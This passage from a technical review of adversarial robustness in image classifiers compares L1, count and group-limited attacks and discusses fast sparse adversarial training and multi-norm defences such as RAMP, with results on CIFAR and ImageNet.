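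That speed matters for training. Earlier attempts to train networks against L1 attacks had mostly failed, and one of the resulting networks kept less than 8% robust accuracy at B = 12. Training with ten steps of L1-APGD produced the network in the first row, which kept about 60% robust accuracy under the strongest attacks, compared with 52% for the next best network.

The exception among the 12 networks had misleading gradients. L1-APGD left it at 41.4% accuracy, while the L1 version of Square Attack, a random search that doesn't use gradients, left it at 20.2%. Croce and Hein therefore combined L1-APGD with this search and another gradient attack in an ensemble called L1-AutoAttack, much as Sparse-AutoAttack combines attacks for count limits.

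### L1-APGD no longer always wins

*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) compared L1-APGD with SLIDE and FMN, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change. The comparison used normally trained networks, with B = 4 on the two CIFAR datasets and 20 on ImageNet. Here a higher figure means a stronger attack.

| Data and network | L1-APGD | SLIDE | FMN |
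|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 96.0% | 90.8% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 96.9% | 89.3% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 97.5% | 93.3% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 97.4% | 91.4% | 92.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 89.0% | 86.3% | 89.7% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 63.5% | 71.1% | 76.0% |

L1-APGD matched or beat FMN on the CIFAR networks but was 12.5 points behind it on ViT-B/16, a transformer. When Shirian and colleagues also capped the change to each value at 4/255, L1-APGD's success rate on ViT-B/16 rose to 67.3%. An extra limit can't make an ideal attack more successful, so the search without the cap must have missed successful perturbations that the total budget allowed.

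These results are for a single budget, which can hide differences between attacks. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compares attacks over all budgets, allowing each the same maximum number of forward and backward passes. Suppose the smallest successful totals that any attack has found for four pictures are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and one attack needs 2, 2 and 4 for the first three and fails on the last. At a budget of 2, it breaks two pictures, as many as all the attacks combined. Over all budgets up to 4, the best totals average 1.5 units below the maximum, while this attack's average 1 unit below if the failure counts as 4, so its score is 1/1.5, or 0.67. The benchmark covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks, and different implementations of the same attack sometimes gave significantly different results. A comparison of L1 attacks should therefore name the implementations used.

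### How much an L1 attack needs large changes

The cap of 4/255 was part of a wider test in which Shirian and colleagues looked for the tightest per-feature cap that kept at least 95% of each attack's success on each network. That cap was 32/255 or less in all 18 combinations of attack and network, and only 2/255 for L1-APGD on one CIFAR-100 network. Under a cap of 2/255, an attacker has to change at least 510 values to reach a total perturbation of 4, whereas four values are enough without a cap.

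The attacks have to search under the cap from the start, because clipping a finished attack to the cap removes part of the change without using it elsewhere. Clipping lowered success by up to 88 percentage points compared with searching under the cap. The figures for SLIDE may slightly overstate how well the capped attack does relative to the uncapped one, because the capped version used the exact projection and the uncapped version used the original approximate one. The effect of a cap varied more on networks trained to resist attacks.

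### Does an L1 limit give the sparsest attacks?

L1 limits are thought to produce sparse changes. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, tested this using ℓp norms with p from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05, on nine network designs and four datasets. They set the radius for each norm, network and dataset so that every attack cut accuracy to a third of its original value.

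They used L1-APGD at p = 1 and a Frank-Wolfe method for larger p. At each step, Frank-Wolfe finds the best permitted picture for the current gradient and moves part of the way towards it. The permitted set is convex, so this move stays inside it and needs no projection. If no feature has reached the edge of its range, the size of the change to feature i in that best picture is proportional to |gᵢ|^(1/(p−1)), where gᵢ is the feature's gradient. For the gradient (5, 3), the ratio between the two changes is 5 to 3 at p = 2, 25 to 9 at p = 1.5 and about 10²² to 1 at p = 1.01. Values of p closer to 1 were numerically unstable.

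Duhme and colleagues measured sparsity in two ways that take the sizes of the changes into account. The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, is higher when a few features account for most of the total. The Hoyer measure for N features is

(√N − ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂) / (√N − 1),

which is 0 if all features change equally and 1 if only one changes. On both measures, sparsity peaked at around p = 1.3 instead of p = 1. The changes also became smoother as p rose, up to about 1.4, and Duhme and colleagues recommend values between 1.3 and 1.5 to anyone who wants both properties.

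The algorithm may account for much of this. Results jumped between p = 1 and p = 1.01, although the two norms differ by at most 8% on a CIFAR-10 picture. Duhme and colleagues attribute the jump to the switch from L1-APGD to Frank-Wolfe. The switch can't explain why sparsity kept rising as p increased from 1.01 to 1.3, since Frank-Wolfe produced all of those attacks. Sparsity may have risen because near p = 1 each Frank-Wolfe step concentrates on very few features, and averaging many such steps spreads the change over all the features involved.

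The study is inconsistent about which algorithm gives sparser changes on the Gini and Hoyer measures, with one passage favouring Frank-Wolfe and another L1-APGD. L1-APGD changed more pixels on most networks, so if the second passage is right, the Gini and Hoyer measures disagree with the pixel count. This can easily happen when an attack makes many tiny changes. These two changes to a CIFAR-10 picture have the same total perturbation.

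| | Ten features by 1 and 1,000 by 0.001 | 55 features by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total change | 11 | 11 |
| Features changed | 1,010 | 55 |
| Hoyer measure | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Gini index | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The first change is sparser by the Hoyer measure, because its thousand tiny changes hardly affect that measure. The second is far sparser by the number of changed features and slightly sparser by the Gini index. Under a count limit, only the number of changed features matters, and the first change breaks any limit below 1,010.

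### Counting a region as one unit

The limits so far count a change the same whether it is next to an already altered pixel or far from one. A group budget counts the changes in one region together. The smallest useful group is the three colour values of one pixel, and larger groups are windows of neighbouring pixels.

In ATOS, the framework of Heshmati and colleagues, the windows overlap. On CIFAR-10 they are 4 pixels wide and 4 high, and a new one starts at every pixel. The attack adds a penalty for each window b,

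Σ_b [1 − exp(−Σ_{i∈b} δᵢ²/(2σ²))].

When σ is small, the penalty for a window is almost 0 if the window is unchanged and nearly 1 if any value in it has changed noticeably. The attack starts with a large σ, for which the penalty behaves like a squared L2 norm, and lowers σ in stages. Like EAD, ATOS has no fixed budget. If the attack fails, it puts more weight on misclassification and starts again.

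The changes cluster because the windows overlap. Away from the edges, one changed pixel touches 16 windows. Four scattered pixels touch 64, while four pixels in a square touch only 25. Even a full block of 16 pixels touches 49, so it uses less of the budget than the four scattered pixels.

Heshmati and colleagues ran ATOS with all three units. Every attack in this table succeeded on every picture, with any wrong class allowed.

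| Unit that the attack penalises | Pixels changed, CIFAR-10 | Pixels changed, ImageNet (ResNet-152) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour values | 10 | 131 |
| Pixels | 6 | 98 |
| Windows | 15 | 666 |

Penalising changed colour values instead of changed pixels reduced the number of changed values on CIFAR-10 from 18 to 14, but spread them over more pixels. Keeping the changes together required two and a half times as many pixels on CIFAR-10 and almost seven times as many on ImageNet. GSE, an earlier group attack, changed fewer pixels than ATOS on the ImageNet network (558 compared with 666), but its changes touched more windows of 8 by 8 pixels (1,392 compared with 998). GSE also failed on 1.6% of the pictures.

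A fixed limit on the number of touched windows would not guarantee a single connected region. With 4-by-4 windows, a limit of 49 allows a full 4-by-4 block of pixels, but it also allows three pixels that are far apart. The limit is looser near the edges unless the windows extend beyond the picture, because pixels there lie in fewer windows. A corner pixel lies in only one window, and a 4-by-4 block in the corner touches only 16 windows.

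## Does robustness to a norm ball carry over to count and total limits?

Researchers also use attacks to train networks. In adversarial training, an attack alters each training picture within a chosen limit, and the network learns to classify the altered picture correctly. The goal is to find the weights θ that minimise the average worst-case loss,

min_θ E[ max_{x′∈S(x)} L(f(x′), y) ],

where S(x) is the set of permitted pictures, L is the training loss and E is the average over the training pictures. Finding the true maximum for every picture would take far too long, so training uses the worst picture the attack finds. The network therefore learns to resist one limit, and only experiments can show whether it resists others. So far, they show that training on a norm ball helps considerably against an attacker who may change five pixels, but very little against one who may change 20.

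### Four radii that don't match

*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* lists the radii commonly used on CIFAR-10. The last two columns of this table give the largest L2 size and the largest total change that each radius allows.

| Limit | Usual radius | Largest L2 size | Largest total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 8/255 | 1.74 | 96 |
| L2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 28 |
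| L1 | 24 | 4.9 | 24 |
| Count | 120 pixels, or 360 values | 19 | 360 |

The four limits differ in strictness, whether measured by total change or by L2 size. The L1 limit is the tightest in total change but the second loosest in L2 size. If a network keeps 50% accuracy at the usual L∞ radius and 40% at the usual L1 radius, we can't conclude that it resists L∞ attacks better, because its L1 accuracy might have been above 50% at a smaller radius.

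The radii also differ. Zhong and Liu trained their networks with 120 changed pixels, but the tests allow only 20. The L1 total of 24 is twice the 12 that Croce and Hein used in their tests.

Duhme and colleagues complain that researchers often choose the radius arbitrarily and justify it by looking at a few attacked images. They instead set each radius so that the attack cuts accuracy to a third, which makes attacks on the same network comparable. This rule can't be used to compare the robustness of different networks, because a more robust network gets a larger radius.

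### What remains when 20 pixels may change

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested eleven CIFAR-10 networks from earlier work on images with 20 changed pixels. Nine were trained against L∞ or L2 attacks and two against Sparse-PGD. Of those two, one used plain adversarial training and the other used TRADES, which trains on the original picture and adds a penalty if the attack changes the network's predictions.

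| Training | Networks | Robust accuracy, three-attack ensemble | With GRS added |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ attacks | 5 | 5.2–8.9% | 2.6–7.4% |
| L2 attacks | 4 | 4.7–13.7% | 3.9–11.1% |
| Sparse attacks, plain | 1 | 35.2% | 31.9% |
| Sparse attacks, TRADES | 1 | 61.3% | 56.3% |

The networks trained on norm balls lose nearly all their accuracy but do much better when fewer pixels may change. The next table gives robust accuracy under the ensemble for one network of each kind. The figures for 20 pixels and for ordinary training come from 2,000 pictures, and the rest come from 1,000.

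| Pixels that may change | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.7% | 0.1% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| L∞ attacks | 44.3% | 23.6% | 10.8% | 6.3% | 0.7% |
| L2 attacks | 59.7% | 31.3% | 13.2% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| Sparse attacks, plain | 72.9% | 59.2% | 47.2% | 35.2% | 19.5% |

When an attack can set five pixels to any value, the L2-trained network keeps ten times as much accuracy as the ordinary one. Those changes can move the image by up to 3.9 in L2, almost eight times the usual training radius, so some of the robustness extends well beyond the ball used in training.

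On ImageNet, L∞ training helped less. With 20 changed pixels, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training kept 17.6% accuracy, and two L∞-trained ResNet-50s kept 19.1% and 16.9%. With 50 pixels, the ordinary network kept 2.6% and the L∞-trained ones kept 7.6% each. An L∞-trained XCiT, a transformer, kept 46.1% at 20 pixels, so accuracy at that limit varied far more among L∞-trained networks than between ordinary and L∞-trained ResNet-50s.

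When attacks are subject to a limit on total perturbation (L1), L2 training protects a network better than L∞ training does. In Croce and Hein's tests of L1-APGD, the L2-trained network had about half the robust accuracy of the L1-trained one, and the L∞-trained network had about an eighth.

These gaps don't measure the effect of the training limit alone, because the networks also differ in design, training data and training method. Among the CIFAR-10 networks that share one design, the PreAct ResNet-18, the L∞-trained version kept 6.3% with 20 changed pixels, the L2-trained version 7.5% and the two sparse-trained versions 35.2% and 61.3%. These four still differ in data and training method. The two sparse-trained networks used the same training attack and limit but are 26 points apart, so the choice of loss can matter about as much as the choice of limit. I think the training limit explains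 much of the gap between the L∞- and L2-trained networks and the weaker sparse-trained one, but measuring how much would take a controlled experiment.

### Why training against sparse attacks is hard

Sparse-PGD training runs 20 attack steps for every batch of images. On one GPU, it took more than five hours for a small CIFAR-10 network and 325 hours for a larger network on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Training with a single attack step would be much faster, and it can work under norm limits. Under a count limit, however, *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* found that going from 20 steps to one lowered robust accuracy from 36.2% to 0% for plain adversarial training and from 61.7% to 31.0% for TRADES.

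The plain version fails through catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the weak attack used in training but not stronger ones. One such network correctly classified 77.5% of the original pictures and 90.4% of the pictures altered by its one-step attack, but none under the ensemble.

The one-step attack mainly picks the wrong pixels. When the researchers scaled its changes down to between 10% and 80% of their original size, accuracy never fell below 69.1%. If the attack had picked the right pixels but changed them too much, these smaller changes should have fooled the network. The ensemble's successful attacks changed almost none of the same pixels. The one-step attack's poor choice of pixels may be why two established remedies for catastrophic overfitting left robust accuracy at 0%.

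A training attack that can change more pixels than the test allows is more likely to include the harmful ones. When training used one-step attacks on 120 pixels, however, accuracy on the original pictures fell to 32.5%, and the attack ensemble still made the model misclassify every picture.

The training loss also changes abruptly with the weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps and works best if the gradient of the loss changes gradually. After a small adjustment, however, the most damaging attack may use a completely different set of pixels. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the worst changes before and after the adjustment, the gradient can jump by as much as

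L_θx ‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + 4L_θ.

Here L_θ limits how fast the class scores change with the weights, and L_θx limits how fast the gradients of those scores change with the image. At the usual radii, two permitted changes can be 26.8 apart in L2 distance under the count limit, 6.9 under the L1 limit, 3.5 under L∞ and 1.0 under L2.

The measured loss was also rougher under a count limit, even with only one changed pixel. The weight gradients from one-step and many-step attacks differed by 15.8 on average, compared with less than 0.001 under each norm limit. A larger distance between δ₁ and δ₂ can't explain this, because two one-pixel changes are at most 2.4 apart, less than the 3.5 possible under L∞. However, the networks had trained with one-step attacks, which often fail under a count limit, so failed training may have partly caused the rough loss, rather than the reverse.

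Even with 20 attack steps, plain Sparse-PGD training works only if the attack stops as soon as it fools the network. Otherwise, the network still overfits to the attack.

### Smoothing the loss

The remedy in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* has two main parts. The first is a trade-off loss that combines the original and the attacked picture:

(1 − α) L(x) + α max L(x′).

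The original image has no worst-case perturbation that can jump, so using it reduces the possible jump in the gradient. With α = 0.5, the term containing the distance between δ₁ and δ₂ halves, and the other term falls from 4L_θ to 3L_θ.

The second part is soft labels. An ordinary label gives "ship" a probability of 1 and every other class 0, while a soft label might give "ship" 0.9 and divide the rest among the other classes. The method computes soft labels from a running average of the network's own earlier predictions. TRADES combines both ideas because it uses the prediction on the original picture as the soft label for the attacked one.

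The researchers also tried adding random noise to the training pictures, which may help because it alters pixels that the one-step attack misses. The table gives robust accuracy with 20 changed pixels after one-step training on CIFAR-10. In the two TRADES rows, the attack maximises either the usual classification loss or the change in the network's predictions.

| Training loss | Alone | With noise | With averaged soft labels | With both |
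|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked pictures only | 0.0% | 0.3% | 29.3% | 43.8% |
| Trade-off loss | 2.6% | 17.5% | 30.3% | 39.2% |
| TRADES, usual loss for the attack | 31.0% | 46.9% | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| TRADES, change in predictions | 55.4% | 55.9% | 59.4% | 62.6% |

Soft labels help more than the trade-off loss, which still overfits when used alone. The paper proves that using any soft label can only lower its upper bound on how fast the loss changes with the weights. This can't fully explain the benefit, because standard label smoothing, which divides a small probability evenly among the classes, left robust accuracy at 0%. Soft labels based on the network's predictions must also help in some other way.

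The best one-step version trained in 50 minutes and reached 63.0% robust accuracy. The original 20-step TRADES network took five and a half hours and reached 61.7%. The 20-step version reached 65.5% with noise and averaged soft labels. However, the original network classified 89.8% of unattacked pictures correctly, compared with 82.5% for the one-step version and 82.2% for the improved 20-step version.

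The one-step and 20-step networks also scored similarly on CIFAR-100, at 52.3% and 55.3% with ten changed pixels. The gap was larger on a set of German traffic signs, where the best one-step network scored 67.8% with 12 changed pixels and the best 20-step network scored 77.6%.

Smoothing also seems to make the gradients less misleading. On the original 20-step TRADES network, accuracy was about 20 points higher under Sparse-PGD than under the random search Sparse-RS. On the best one-step network, the gap was about two points. But the robust accuracies of the smoothed networks come from the three-attack ensemble alone. GRS lowered the upper bound on the original TRADES network's robust accuracy by five points and might lower theirs too.

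### When two limits conflict

Demontis and colleagues showed that training a linear classifier against an L1 attacker pushes its weights in the opposite direction from training against an L∞ attacker. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proved that no classifier, linear or not, can resist both attackers on a simple problem that Tsipras and colleagues introduced.

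The inputs belong to class +1 or −1. The first feature equals the class with probability, say, 95%, and has the opposite sign otherwise. There are also many weak features, say 10,000, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 for class +1 or −0.03 for class −1. One weak feature barely helps predict the class, but the sign of the sum of all of them matches the class 99.9% of the time.

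A classifier that uses only the first feature withstands any L∞ change below 1, but an attacker allowed a total change of 2 can move that feature from 1 to −1. If a classifier uses the sum instead, an L∞ attacker can reverse a typical sum by shifting every weak feature by 0.06, whereas an L1 attacker needs a total change of about 300.

No classifier can be robust to both attacks. If the L∞ attacker shifts all the weak features of a class +1 input down by 0.06, the first feature is still +1 with probability 95%, and the weak features have a mean of −0.03. If the L1 attacker reverses the first feature of a class −1 input, that feature becomes +1 with probability 95%, and the weak features keep their mean of −0.03. The two kinds of attacked input have identical distributions but opposite labels, so any answer must be wrong for one of them. Averaged over both attacks, the error rate is at least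 50%, no better than giving every input the same label.

The L1 attack in this argument changes only one feature, so the result also holds for a count limit of one, provided the feature can move between −1 and 1.

Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that real data are much more complicated. The conflict also depends on the radii, since the L∞ attacker must be able to reverse the weak features. With other settings, a nonlinear classifier can resist each attacker separately, but it still fails if an attacker can use part of each perturbation limit on the same input. A linear classifier that resists both attackers also resists such mixtures, because the effect of a mixture is a weighted average of the separate effects.

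They found a milder conflict on real images. Training against several kinds of attack together usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error compared with training against each separately. The worst case was an MNIST network trained on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks. It appeared to resist all three, but gradient-free attacks cut its accuracy to 52%. Misleading gradients had weakened the L1 and L2 attacks during training, so the network had learned little from them.

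### One network for several norms

Researchers measure robustness to several limits at once with union accuracy, the share of test pictures that the network still classifies correctly under every attack. It cannot exceed the accuracy under the strongest single attack, and it is usually lower because different attacks fool the network on different pictures.

To resist L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together, a network can train on the most damaging of the three for each picture, on all three, or on one chosen at random. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) reports that training on the most damaging attack gives good union accuracy but lowers accuracy on unattacked pictures. Training on all three does the reverse, and random choice takes the least computation.

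They also found that an L∞-robust network lost much of its L∞ robustness after they trained it on L1 attacks for a single pass through the data. Their method, RAMP, therefore runs both attacks on each picture and trains on the more damaging result. If the network still classifies the picture correctly under the attack it already resists, RAMP also penalises any difference between the network's predictions under the two attacks. It then adds useful parts of the weight updates from ordinary training to preserve accuracy on unattacked pictures.

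RAMP leaves out the L2 attack because Jiang and Singh consider the main conflict to be between L∞ and L1. They base this on the volumes of the balls, but at their radii of 8/255 (L∞), 0.5 (L2) and 12 (L1), the L1 ball has the smallest volume. Croce and Hein's result on convex hulls supports the choice better, because it implies that a linear classifier robust at those L∞ and L1 radii is also robust up to an L2 radius of about 0.61, which is larger than 0.5.

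A CIFAR-10 network trained from scratch with RAMP reached a union accuracy of 44.6% and classified 81.2% of unattacked pictures correctly. The networks trained on single norms in Croce and Hein's comparison classified 87.1% to 91.5% of unattacked pictures correctly, although they had different designs. When Jiang and Singh started from networks that were already robust to one norm, union accuracy reached 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet. One network can therefore resist attacks in all three norms on about half of the CIFAR-10 pictures, but it loses perhaps 6 to 10 points of accuracy on unattacked ones.

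Progress since then has been modest. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) uses a mixture of experts, a network made of several specialised parts. Its union accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 18.2%, compared with 15.9% for the better of two earlier methods. On ImageNet-100, it raised union accuracy from 37.5% to 39.7%, with 73.6% accuracy on unattacked pictures. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 under L1 attacks alone was 28.4%, so it classified about 10% of the pictures correctly under those attacks but not under L2 or L∞ attacks.

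*S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights to Jiang and Singh's method and reports the highest union accuracy yet on CIFAR-10 for two sets of radii. In the first set, the radii are 2/255 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. An L∞ change of 2/255 has an L2 size of at most 0.43, so the L2 ball contains the L∞ ball and only two of the three limits matter. The second set (8/255, 1.5 and 12) is harder because none of its three balls contains another and the L2 radius is far above 0.61.

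None of these methods trains against a count limit. An L1 total of 12 is only enough to change four pixels freely, so we can't tell from union accuracy over the three norms how a network would do in the 20-pixel tests.
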